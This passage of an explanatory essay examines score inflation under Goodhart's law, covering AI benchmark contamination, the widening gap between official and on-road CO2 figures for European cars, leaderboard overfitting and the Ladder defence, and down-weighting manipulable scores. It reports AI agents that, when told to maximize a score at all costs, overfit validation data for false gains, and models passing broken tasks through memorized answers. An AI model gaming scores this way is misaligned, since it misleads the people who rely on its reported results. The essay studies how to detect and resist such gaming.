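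Output figures are still useful for deciding whether to buy a tool. To find out whether benchmark gains were inflated, researchers would have to measure the step the benchmark tests. They could have programmers do similar tasks with an older and a newer model, and time each task until a reviewer accepts the result. If the newer model scores 20 points higher on the benchmark but saves no time on tasks of the same kind, inflation becomes a likely explanation. METR suggests a related study, comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

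### Problems without a known answer

A model cannot have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems from mathematical research, is built on this idea. Epoch AI discusses it in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an interview with two of its benchmark developers.

Success on an open problem is hard to fake because a proof is correct no matter how many attempts came before it. The number of attempts affects only how reliable and expensive the model is. By contrast, when a developer publishes the best of 27 scores, luck can make the model look better than it is. A model that solved 2 of 50 open problems would have shown real ability on those two, even if its scores on every older benchmark were inflated.

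Even a solution to an unsolved problem would leave some doubts. The problem may be unsolved because few people have tried it, and the answer may already exist in a paper that specialists overlooked. Mathematicians may also have helped the model by choosing a promising approach. Nearly all older models would score zero on such problems, so the results can show that models have reached a new level, but not how much of their earlier progress was real.

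The audit of SWE-bench Pro is a more everyday example of AI doing useful work without an answer key. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents examined them by running tests and reading the surrounding code. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks and agreed with the agents' classification of the problem in 74% of cases. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task. OpenAI says checks this thorough were too costly or impractical at this scale until recently. The company is describing its own product, a researcher made the final decisions in the agent review, and the engineers could see the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. Still, this result is hard to explain by inflated benchmark scores.

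### What each yardstick can establish

The yardsticks answer different questions, and each leaves at least one other explanation open.

| Yardstick | What it can establish | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Whether a score depends on particular questions | The new questions are harder or easier |
| Removing leaked questions | How much a score depends on questions the model has seen | The model could have answered some of them anyway |
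| Benchmarks that developers don't report | Whether progress is limited to the advertised tests | Developers improved most at the work those tests cover |
| Audits of tasks | How far a score can be trusted, and the least that sound tasks must have contributed | Reviewers misjudged which tasks were broken |
| Expert review of the work | Whether work that passes the tests is good enough to use | Reviewers are strict, or models had no chance to revise |
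| Other tasks in the same field | Whether a gain is general or specific | The tasks call for different skills |
| Finished output | Whether a tool helps in practice | Other steps limit how much gets done |
| Unsolved problems | Whether a model can do something new | People helped, or an answer already existed |

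## Resetting the standard

An evaluator that stops trusting its scores can reset the standard. This *recalibration* takes one of four forms, and each affects comparisons over time differently.

| Recalibration | What changes | Comparing old and new results |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bar | The score an agent needs | Scores stay comparable, but a pass means something different |
| New test | The tasks or the test conditions | Possible only if some agents or questions appear in both tests |
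| Re-based scale | The number that a given performance earns | A conversion table is enough |
| Repaired items | Faulty questions or answer keys | Earlier agents need new scores on the repaired version |

In 1995 the College Board, which runs the SAT, re-based the test's scale. The average score on each half had originally been 500 but had since fallen, so the Board adjusted the scale to bring the averages back to about 500. Suppose a pupil's answers would have earned 430 on the old scale and earned 500 on the new one. A college that compared the 500 with last year's 430 without using the conversion table would mistake the change of scale for 70 points of progress.

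Repairing a benchmark can change scores just as much. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them broken in the ways OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found, and two models each pass 72 tasks. The first passes only sound tasks, so when the evaluator removes the broken ones, its score rises to 72 out of 80, or 90%. The second passes 12 of the broken tasks because it had memorized their answers, so it gets 60 out of 80, or 75%. An older model's score on the original 100 tasks can't be compared with either result.

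### Europe's old fuel test

Researchers can check what a reset achieved for cars because the goal is easy to observe. The European Union wants new cars to emit less CO2, and nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2, so drivers can estimate their cars' emissions from the fuel they buy. The proxy is the CO2 a car emits in an official laboratory test, in grams per kilometre. In 2009 the EU adopted binding limits on the average score of each manufacturer's new cars. Lower scores are better, so the EU raises the standard by lowering the limit.

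Until 2017, the test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), last amended in the 1990s. According to a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group (ICCT, 2013), the NEDC was not originally designed to measure fuel consumption or CO2.

The *gap* is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official figure. A car with an official figure of 120 g/km that emits 150 g/km on the road has a gap of 25%. The ICCT's longest record comes from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. The table combines figures from *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) and *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024). The 2009 value is calculated from their averages of 172 g/km on the road and 146 g/km in the test.

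| Year of manufacture | Gap under the old test |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% |
| 2009 | 18% |
| 2010 | 21% |
| 2011 | 24% |
| 2016 | 37% |
| 2017 | 37% |
| 2018 | 33% |
| 2019 | about 30% |

People who log their fuel may drive more carefully than others. That would distort the size of the gap, but it would explain the rise only if the website's users had become less careful. Tietge and colleagues also found a rise when they combined 15 sources from eight countries, covering about 1.3 million cars. The average gap grew from 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017.

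The limits worked very well by official measurements, but much less well on the road. Official emissions fell by about 1% a year until 2007 and by about 3% a year afterwards, and manufacturers met the 2015 target of 130 g/km two years early. But between 2009 and 2019, the official emissions of new combustion cars in Germany fell by 11.4%, while their emissions on the road fell by only 2.0%. By the formula used for school tests, 82% of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

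The limits cannot be the only cause, because the gap had more than doubled before they existed. Official figures also determined car taxes in some countries and helped to sell cars. ICCT (2017) compared four markets and found that the gap had also grown in the United States, China and Japan, though most steeply in the EU.

### How manufacturers widened the gap

In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers set to match the resistance of a real road. To find that resistance, the manufacturer does a *coastdown* test, in which the car rolls freely on a track while technicians measure how quickly it slows. A car that rolls unusually well in this test faces less resistance in the laboratory and burns less fuel there. ICCT (2016), a fact sheet on these tests, attributes about a third of the 40% gap in 2014, or about 13 percentage points, to manufacturers' systematic use of tolerances and vague definitions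 in the coastdown rules.

The laboratory test also had tolerances, and manufacturers seem to have used those too. Some technology saves more fuel in the test than on the road. For example, a system that stops the engine when the car is stationary helps most in a test that includes many long stops. In *Mind the Gap 2016* (2016), the campaign group Transport & Environment raised the possibility that some manufacturers had used illegal software to lower their results.

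Road conditions also affect the gap. The review article *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* estimated the 2015 gap at about 40% but found that it could range from 19% to 60% depending on traffic. Heavier traffic or faster driving could therefore have widened the gap without any action by manufacturers.

Drivers' habits are unlikely to explain most of the rise. When a manufacturer redesigned a model, that model's gap tended to jump, and drivers are unlikely to have changed their habits at the same moment. Audi's cars also had a larger gap than average under the old test but a smaller one under its replacement. If the way Audi drivers drove had caused the larger gap, it should have stayed large under the new test.

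The gaps also spread out as they grew, so the official figures became less useful for comparing cars.

### What the new test changed

The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later, with the transition complete in 2020. Its designers wanted it to represent real driving better. ICCT (2015) had predicted that the gap between test results and real driving would reach about 50% by 2020 under the old test, and that the new test would cut it roughly in half.

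The first results were better than that. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) put the gap for 2018 cars at 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. A car that emits 156 g/km on the road would have an official figure of 120 g/km under the old test and about 144 g/km under the new one.

The gap then began to grow again. The table excludes plug-in hybrids.

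| Source of road data | 2018 cars | 2021 cars | 2022 cars | 2023 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' logs, 2024 analysis | 7.7% | 12.3% | 14.1% | – |
| Drivers' logs, 2026 analysis | about 8% | about 11% | 11–12% | 12% |
| On-board monitors, 2026 analysis | – | 17.7% | 18.3% | 19.2% |

The two analyses of drivers' logs use different methods, so combining their results into one series would show a false drop after 2022. For example, the 2026 analysis assumes 2.6% less CO2 per litre of petrol, which alone reduces a gap of 14.1% to about 11%. Depending on the analysis, the gap grew back either about as fast as it grew under the old test in the 2000s or a little over half as fast. In the newer analysis, it seems to have stopped growing in 2024.

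The on-board monitors are the better audit measure. The EU has required them in new cars with combustion engines since 2021, and they record all the fuel a car burns. Díaz and colleagues used readings from about 8 million cars, including plug-in hybrids. They think the monitors show a larger gap mainly because they cover company cars, which make up around 60% of new registrations and tend to exceed their official figures by more than private cars do.

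The small rise in the gap from 2021 to 2023 is less certain than the gap's overall level. Data were available for only 13% of the 2023 combustion cars, and without a correction for the mix of models, their gap would be 22–23% instead of 19.2%. But drivers' logs show a rise of about the same size.

ACEA, the European carmakers' association, objected to the 2024 analysis. A spokesperson said in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* that drivers' logs were not fully representative and that only the on-board monitors were an official source. The monitor data later showed a larger gap than the logs had.

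ACEA also said that the main purpose of a laboratory test is to let customers compare cars. The new test still does this imperfectly. From 2021 to 2023, Toyota's combustion cars emitted an average of 9% more than their official figures, while Renault's and Fiat's emitted 26% more. At those rates, a Toyota with an official figure of 120 g/km would emit about 131 on the road, and a Fiat with an official figure of 110 would emit about 139.

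Changing the test narrowed the gap between official and road emission levels, but most of the later improvement in official emissions still did not occur on the road. Between 2018 and 2022, official emissions under the new test fell by 7.3%, while road emissions fell by 2.3%, according to the 2024 analysis. About 68% of the official reduction was therefore absent on the road, not much less than the 82% under the old test.

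### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on electricity from the mains until its battery is low, and then on fuel. Its official emissions therefore depend on the share of its driving that is electric. The test assumes this share, called the *utility factor*, instead of measuring it, and the assumed share is higher for cars with a longer electric range.

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 150 g/km on fuel and nothing on electricity. If the test assumes that the car covers 80% of its distance on electricity, its official figure is 30 g/km. If drivers cover only 30% on electricity, it actually emits 105 g/km, which is 250% more than the official figure. Now the manufacturer fits a bigger battery, and the test assumes 85%. The official figure drops to 22.5 g/km. If drivers charge the car no more than before and still cover 30% on electricity, emissions stay at 105 g/km and the gap grows to 367%.

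In the monitor data that Díaz and colleagues analysed, plug-in hybrids' real emissions exceeded their official figures by 265% in 2021, 323% in 2022 and 401% in 2023. Including them raises the average gap for all cars with combustion engines over those years from 18% to 47%.

Transport & Environment has since looked at 220,000 plug-in hybrids from 2024. According to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, they emitted 145 g/km on the road and 24 in the test, compared with 138 and 28 for 2023 cars. Road emissions rose by 5% while official emissions fell by 14%, so most of the increase in the ratio between them came from the lower official figure. The group's earlier *Real-world CO₂ emissions of PHEVs* found that 2023 cars emitted 5% more on the road than 2021 cars, despite having a 25% longer average electric range.

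A manufacturer can lower a car's official figure without manipulating any measurement by extending its electric range, whether or not the owner ever plugs it in.

The EU is keeping the test and correcting the faulty assumption. The first correction to the utility factor took effect for some cars in 2025, and a second should follow in 2027–28. Official emissions should then rise for cars that have not changed, as they did with the move to WLTP. Carmakers want the EU to cancel the second correction.

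### Correcting the official figure with road data

EU law also requires the European Commission to consider adjusting manufacturers' results from 2030 if the gap keeps growing. Dornoff and colleagues worked out how such an adjustment could operate and think it could start in 2027.

In one example, a manufacturer's petrol cars emit 12% more on the road than in the test in the base years 2021–22. This gap grows to 16% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. In 2027 its new cars average 80 g/km in the test, exactly on target. The regulator multiplies that by 1.18, using the average gap for 2023 and 2024, to estimate road emissions of 94.4 g/km. It adds 3.8 g/km to make up for the excess emissions of the 2023 cars, then divides the total by 1.12, the ratio of road to test emissions in the base years. The corrected figure is 87.7 g/km, so the manufacturer misses its target by 7.7 g/km.

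Under this rule, a manufacturer that widened its gap would have to make up for the increase four years later. But one with a gap of 26% in the base years could keep that gap, because the rule applies only to growth. The rule would also hold manufacturers responsible for changes in how their customers drive.

### New versions of AI benchmarks

AI researchers have no direct measure of general ability, and they replace their tests far more often. The ARC-AGI puzzles (unrelated to the school-science test ARC) have gone through three versions. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. In each puzzle, a solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but made the puzzles harder for AI models. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions, so players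 must discover the goal by trying things out.

Each version is a new test, so a drop from 90% on the first to 30% on the third would not mean that a model had become worse at anything.

The harness can change too, even when the test stays the same. Suppose an older model scores 35% in a standard harness, and a newer one scores 40% in the same harness and 60% in one that its developer built. The models differ by 5 points in the standard harness. Reporting an improvement from 35% to 60% would credit the newer model with 20 points that came from the software around it.

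Composite indices average several benchmarks into a single number, which hides such changes. If a model scores 90% on an easy test and 40% on a hard one, its index is 65. If the publisher replaces the easy test with one on which the model scores 20%, the index falls to 30. Comparing the model with earlier ones then requires recalculating their indices with the new set of tests.

### Putting different tests on one scale

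Statisticians can sometimes connect an old test to a new one instead of starting again. A common method assumes that an agent's chance of success depends on the difference between its ability *a* and the difficulty *d* of the task:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

This is a logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
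| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point, and to share that zero point, the two tests need something in common, such as a set of questions, called *anchor items*, or an agent that takes both.

Suppose the old test has difficulty 0, and model A scores 73% on it, which puts A's ability at 1. A then scores 50% on a new test, so the new test has difficulty 1. Model B never took the old test but scores 73% on the new one, which puts B's ability at 2. The formula predicts that B would have scored 88% on the old test.

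The conversion between Europe's two fuel tests is a simpler link of this kind. To extend the old series to 2022, Dornoff and colleagues divided WLTP figures by 1.21, a factor from the European Commission's research centre. On that basis, official emissions from the cars in their sample fell by 19.5% from 2009 to 2022, while road emissions fell by 5.8%.

### Why fast saturation does not prove inflation

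Benchmark scores sometimes rise from very low to saturation within a year or two. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models surpassed human performance within 18 months. The way a test is built can produce gains this fast, though they may look suspicious.

Ho and colleagues add a slope to the logistic formula, where it multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can soon do most. The table shows how long scores would take to climb from 12% to 88% if real ability grew by 0.55 units a year, their estimate for the leading models.

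| Slope | Rise in ability needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 units | about 7 years |
| 4 | 1 unit | about 22 months |
| 8 | half a unit | about 11 months |

Ability improves at the same rate in every row, and nobody games the score.

A test can also stop being useful when it leaks. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question separates the best models well only if its difficulty is close to their ability and developers have not been able to prepare for it. When every leading model gets a question right, the scores alone cannot show whether the models learned to solve it or had seen the answer.

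### When anchor items leak

Linked scales are vulnerable to leaks in a way that single tests are not. Suppose two yearly exams share ten anchor questions with difficulty 0. The first year's pupils have ability 0 and get 50% of the anchors right. The anchors then leak. The second year's pupils also have ability 0, and they get 50% on the new questions, which also have difficulty 0, but 73% on the anchors.

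| | True value | Value found through the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the first year's pupils | 0 | 0 |
| Ability of the second year's pupils | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty of the new questions | 0 | 1 |

A statistician who sees only the answers will draw two wrong conclusions that support each other: that the second group is better, and that the new questions are harder. The group's score of 73% on questions of difficulty 0 implies an ability of 1, and if a group that able got only half of the new questions right, those questions must be harder.

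The error also affects pupils who never saw the leaked questions. A third group with ability 0 that scores 50% on the same new questions will be given an estimated ability of 1. If those questions become the anchors for the next exam, its ability estimates will also be one unit too high. If only two of the ten anchors had leaked, the statistician might have noticed that they had become much easier than the other eight. But when all ten leak, comparing the anchors with each other shows nothing odd.

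A shared AI model can cause the same error. Suppose model A, with a true ability of 1, has trained on the old test's questions and scores 88% on that test instead of 73%. The link then puts A's ability at 2, and therefore the new test's difficulty at 2 instead of 1. Model B, which scores 73% on the new test, appears to have an ability of 3 instead of 2, even if its developer did nothing wrong.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

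Epoch AI uses Ho and colleagues' method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks AI progress as benchmarks come into and fall out of use. In their study, Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks through 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible pairings. To ensure enough overlap, they excluded models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, whose slope is fixed at 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses different units, so its numbers are very different, but as with the SAT, changing the units doesn't change the ability being measured.

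The scale shifts for other reasons too. When Epoch adds new results and refits the formula, the estimate for an old model can change. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because too few models do well on them to estimate that difficulty precisely.

A comparison with METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate) offers some support for the scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between ability and time horizon on 60% of the models that METR had also tested. For the remaining 40%, ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. The linked scale therefore seems to carry more information than a typical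 benchmark, although training aimed at similar tasks could raise both ability scores and time horizons.

It is harder to tell whether a change in the trend is real. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Models that reason at length before answering arrived that year, which could explain faster progress. But the same method gave false positives in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. The index would also have risen faster if developers had become better at raising scores on many benchmarks at once.

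## Designing measures that inflate more slowly

Resetting a standard corrects inflation that has already happened. An evaluator can also try to slow future inflation by changing what agents learn about their scores, what the measure contains, or how much a high score is worth.

### Reporting fewer scores

Agents need feedback to find out which tricks work. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, entrants download the test questions without the answers and submit predictions repeatedly. A public leaderboard shows how each submission scored on one part of the test. Scores on the other part stay hidden until the end and determine who wins.

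Exact scores can reveal hidden answers. Suppose every answer is yes or no, the public part has 4,000 questions, and an entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. About half will score above 50% by luck. If the entrant combines those sets by majority vote on each question, the combined answers will score about 61% on the public part but only 50% on any other questions. This is an extreme case of *overfitting*, or fitting the quirks of particular test questions.

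Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals much less. The organizer chooses a margin η and treats every submission after the first in the same way:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If it is more than η below the last published figure, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
3. Otherwise, publish the old figure again.

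With a margin of one percentage point, a competition might go like this:

| Submission | Error on the hidden answers | Must be below | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | – | 30% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.2% | 28% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 28% | 27% |

The entrant learns only that submissions 2 and 4 fell short, not by how much. The drawback is that the Ladder also hides small but real improvements.

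Blum and Hardt define a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point, between the published figure and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With *n* hidden answers, *k* submissions and a suitable margin, they proved that this error very probably stays below a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The proof bounds how much an entrant can learn from the feedback. With a margin of η, the published figure can fall only about 1/η times, which limits how many different sequences of feedback the competition can produce, and therefore how many different submissions that feedback could lead to. A wider margin reveals less but makes the published figure coarser.

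Extra submissions loosen the bound only slightly, because *k* appears only inside a logarithm. With 4,000 hidden answers and the best margin, the full version of the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the published figure is within about 22 percentage points of the truth after 1,000 submissions, and within about 26 after a million. The guarantee is weak but holds against any strategy. If exact scores are published instead, the gain from the random-guess attack roughly doubles whenever the number of submissions quadruples, until it nears the maximum.

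In simulated attacks with 4,000 hidden answers, the error in the Ladder's score was no larger than random guessing would produce by chance, while Kaggle's usual method was badly biased. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a real competition with 1,785 submissions, and the ranking barely changed. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the result is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but not that it helps.

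*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if one participant holds several accounts, the number of hidden answers the method needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This weakness matters for AI developers, who may test many private versions of a model. Large tests are expensive, and even with one account, halving the error in the original bound takes about eight times as many answers. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced that to a little under six times by adding randomness.

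### How much harm repeated testing did

The researchers who designed these defences thought the problem was common. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) stated that Kaggle competitions frequently revealed significant overfitting to the public part of the test set.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) checked this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by comparing scores on the public and secret parts of 120 competitions, and found little sign of it. Even among the best submissions, the public score typically overstated accuracy by less than one percentage point, if at all. Among the competitions they examined in detail, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, and its public and secret scores still agreed closely.

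Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but each used an unusual test. One test had only 90 examples in its public part, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 examples.

These results are reassuring about honest trial and error, but Kaggle entrants have little reason to inflate their public scores. The secret part decides who wins, so an entrant who overfits to the public part may lose. By contrast, an AI developer is rewarded for the benchmark score it publishes.

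In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing settings, such as how fast a model learns, on separate validation data, as textbooks recommend, with choosing them on the test itself. Choosing by the test raised scores by an average of about 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, an image recognition test, and about 1.3 on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition test. Both methods led to the same settings in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of searches.

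In Fregonara and colleagues' study, the rankings hardly changed when researchers used the test to choose every model's settings, but they could change if only some models had this advantage. On MRPC, the best model scored 86.2% and the second-best 86.0% when their settings were chosen without the test. Using the test to choose only the second model's settings would have raised its score to 87.1% and put it first.

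Each search in that study tried only 30 random combinations of settings, so it gives little evidence about what happens when thousands of developers reuse one test for years, or when AI agents search more cleverly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied such agents on eight machine-learning tasks. With a version of the Ladder that revealed only whether each model beat the previous best, the agents did about as well as they did with full scores.

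But when the agents had the validation data itself and instructions to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded improvements scored more than 10% better on that data than on data the agents had never seen. A fresh agent with only a short description of the method could not reproduce these false gains, though it could usually reproduce real ones. Bertran and colleagues therefore used reproduction as an audit, which caught every case of exploitation and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones.

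*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that hides the answers from its research agents. A separate program scores every attempt, and the system makes its final choice using data that played no part in the search. With these controls in place, Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy scoring, rather than memorized data, had caused the overfitting in earlier work. If scores collapse on a second test, the first test may therefore need to be more reliable as well as more secret.

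### Questions nobody has seen

Limiting feedback does not help if developers can download the answers. An evaluator can keep questions secret, replace them regularly or write new ones for each round.

Suppose a model gets 60% of unseen questions right and 95% of leaked ones. Each month, a tenth of the remaining secret questions leak. If the evaluator never replaces questions, about 72% have leaked after a year, and the model's score has risen to 85% without any improvement in ability. If the evaluator replaces the whole set every three months, the leaked share never exceeds about 27% and the score never exceeds about 70%.

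Replacing questions can make scores less precise. Good questions are expensive to write, so new sets tend to be small, and a score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. New questions may also be harder. Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy fell by 3–15% on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on a new version of ImageNet, a larger image test. The models' ranking stayed the same, and most of the drop seems to have come from differences between the old and new images. Anchor items would help measure such differences, but they may have leaked.

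Kompete-Bench uses recent Kaggle competitions to keep its content fresh, and compares AI agents with the people on the real leaderboards. *KompeteAI* (2025) introduced it after a check of MLE-bench, an older benchmark that also uses Kaggle competitions but ranks agents with its own scoring. When the agents' solutions were submitted to Kaggle itself, the agents that the paper compared with its own system won medals less often than MLE-bench had indicated.

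That check scored the same competitions in two ways, so it measured a fault in MLE-bench's scoring rather than the benefit of newer content. On Kompete-Bench, the developers' own agent finished far behind the top teams, but they attribute this to the demands of recent competitions, such as finding outside data. To isolate the effect of newer content, researchers would need to run the same agents on old and new competitions of similar difficulty.

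Secret questions can leak during the test. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. New questions also don't remove the advantage of having practiced a familiar format.

### Giving the score less weight

An evaluator can also make gaming less worthwhile by deliberately relying on a score less than the data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2019) argue in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that this can help the evaluator judge agents more accurately.

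One of their examples is a search engine that wants to rank websites by relevance, although some owners are better than others at making their sites look relevant. Let β be the weight of the score, meaning how much an agent's reward rises with each extra point. Agents game more when the weight is higher, and those with more gaming ability γ respond more strongly:

score = true quality + β·γ

The evaluator wants each agent's reward to match its quality, and can adjust for the average amount of gaming. Suppose quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The variance of gaming is then β², so lowering the weight β from 1 to 0.5 raises the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.89.

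| Weight on the score | Average squared error in rewards |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same reward for everyone) | 1.00 |
| 1 (right if nobody gamed) | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (where repeated corrections settle) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best weight to commit to) | 0.29 |

If an evaluator starts with a weight of 1, scores become less informative, and the best weight for the new scores is 0.5. At 0.5 agents game less, so scores become more informative and the evaluator raises the weight to 0.8. The corrections get smaller until the weight settles at 0.68, where the evaluator has no reason to change it, given how agents are behaving.

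A weight slightly below 0.68 is even better. Although 0.68 is the best weight for the current scores, lowering it slightly does almost no harm and reduces gaming, which makes every score more informative. The benefit outweighs the harm until the weight reaches 0.59.

The evaluator will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Once agents have produced their scores expecting that weight, the best weight for those scores is 0.74, which would cut the error to 0.26. But if agents expect the evaluator to raise the weight, they will game more from the start, and the weight will end up at 0.68 again.

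Competition makes the commitment harder still. A large search engine can influence how much website owners game its rankings, because they adapt to its rules. A small bank cannot change how borrowers treat their credit scores, so underweighting those scores would only make its decisions worse than its rivals'. The same is true of a college that underweights an admission test applicants take for many colleges. Frankel and Kartik suggest that such evaluators would need government intervention or an agreement among themselves to make the commitment.

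In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9%. It can help much more when low-quality agents game the most. If everyone games equally, as in Holmström's model, it doesn't help.

The advice reverses if the evaluator values gaming ability enough. A student who is good at preparing for a test may also be good at preparing for university exams. In the example, if that ability makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator wants to reward, the best weight is above the one where corrections settle. When scores also depend on useful effort, weaker rewards may reduce that effort along with gaming. These results come from a mathematical model that assumes the evaluator uses a linear rule.

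### Several measures at once

Frankel and Kartik also suggest relying more on measures that are hard to manipulate. A lender might give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history than to how much of the available credit the borrower is using, if the history is harder to change.

Combining measures helps most when different agents are good at gaming different ones. Suppose an evaluator averages several measures, each with a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The table shows the average's correlation with quality.

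| Number of measures | Skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming another | The two skills have a correlation of 0.5 | The same agents are best at gaming all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Ten benchmarks that all use multiple-choice questions may be little better than one. A mix of exams, supervised projects and later results in harder courses would probably inflate more slowly, because coaching for one doesn't help as much with the others.

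Extra measures also cover more of the goal. A school that neglects science because the government tests only mathematics has less reason to do so once the government tests science too. But teachers can then drill pupils for both tests, and whatever remains untested may get even less time.

Adding measures makes evaluation more elaborate, as expected from the treadmill. As measures accumulate, honest agents have to do well on all of them, and the evaluator has to check them all. If John and colleagues are right that proxies serve their goals less well in more complex systems, the extra measures may eventually cause new failures. Letting agents choose which results to publish is worse, because the best of ten benchmark scores is partly luck.

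The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, on managing by numbers, recommends overlapping measures that managers regularly retire and update. It says managers should use these measures to decide what to investigate, not to trigger rewards or penalties directly. For example, if a school's results rise steeply on one test but not on another, an inspector could visit before anyone gets a bonus. This also gives each score less weight. It requires people with the time and judgement to investigate, and if every visit ends in a penalty, schools will start gaming the measures that prompt visits.

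### Why an inflation target can work

Central banks' inflation targets seem to contradict the claim that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Charles Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. He evidently didn't object to targets in general, or even to those based on an imperfect measure such as the consumer price index (CPI).

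According to the post, Goodhart's original claim was about statistical regularities. Suppose a central bank wants stable prices and notices that prices rise more slowly when the quantity of money grows slowly. If it targets the quantity of money, banks and their customers may change how they use money, and the link with prices may break. A central bank that targets inflation doesn't need that link. Likewise, a vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox cases targets those cases directly.

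Inflation targets differ in other ways from most of the proxies in earlier sections. As a reader commented under the post, it would be a problem if the central bank compiled the inflation statistics itself. A bank that can't alter the index has to influence the prices in it. The central bank also isn't competing for a prize for the lowest inflation. Its target can stay at 2% for decades, which avoids the ratchet effect.

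Those conditions are hard to reproduce for AI benchmarks. Developers can train on questions similar to the benchmark's and choose which scores to publish, and every record becomes the score the next developer tries to beat. Researchers also disagree about what general ability is, so they can't measure it as directly as the price of a basket of goods.

Even the direct measures are less direct than the post implies. If doctors detect 80 of 100 smallpox cases and then halve their testing, they may report only 40 cases even though just as many people are ill. Another reader similarly objected that targeting 2% inflation may be weakening its link to a good economy. The CPI is close to a direct measure of price stability, but it is still a proxy for a good economy.
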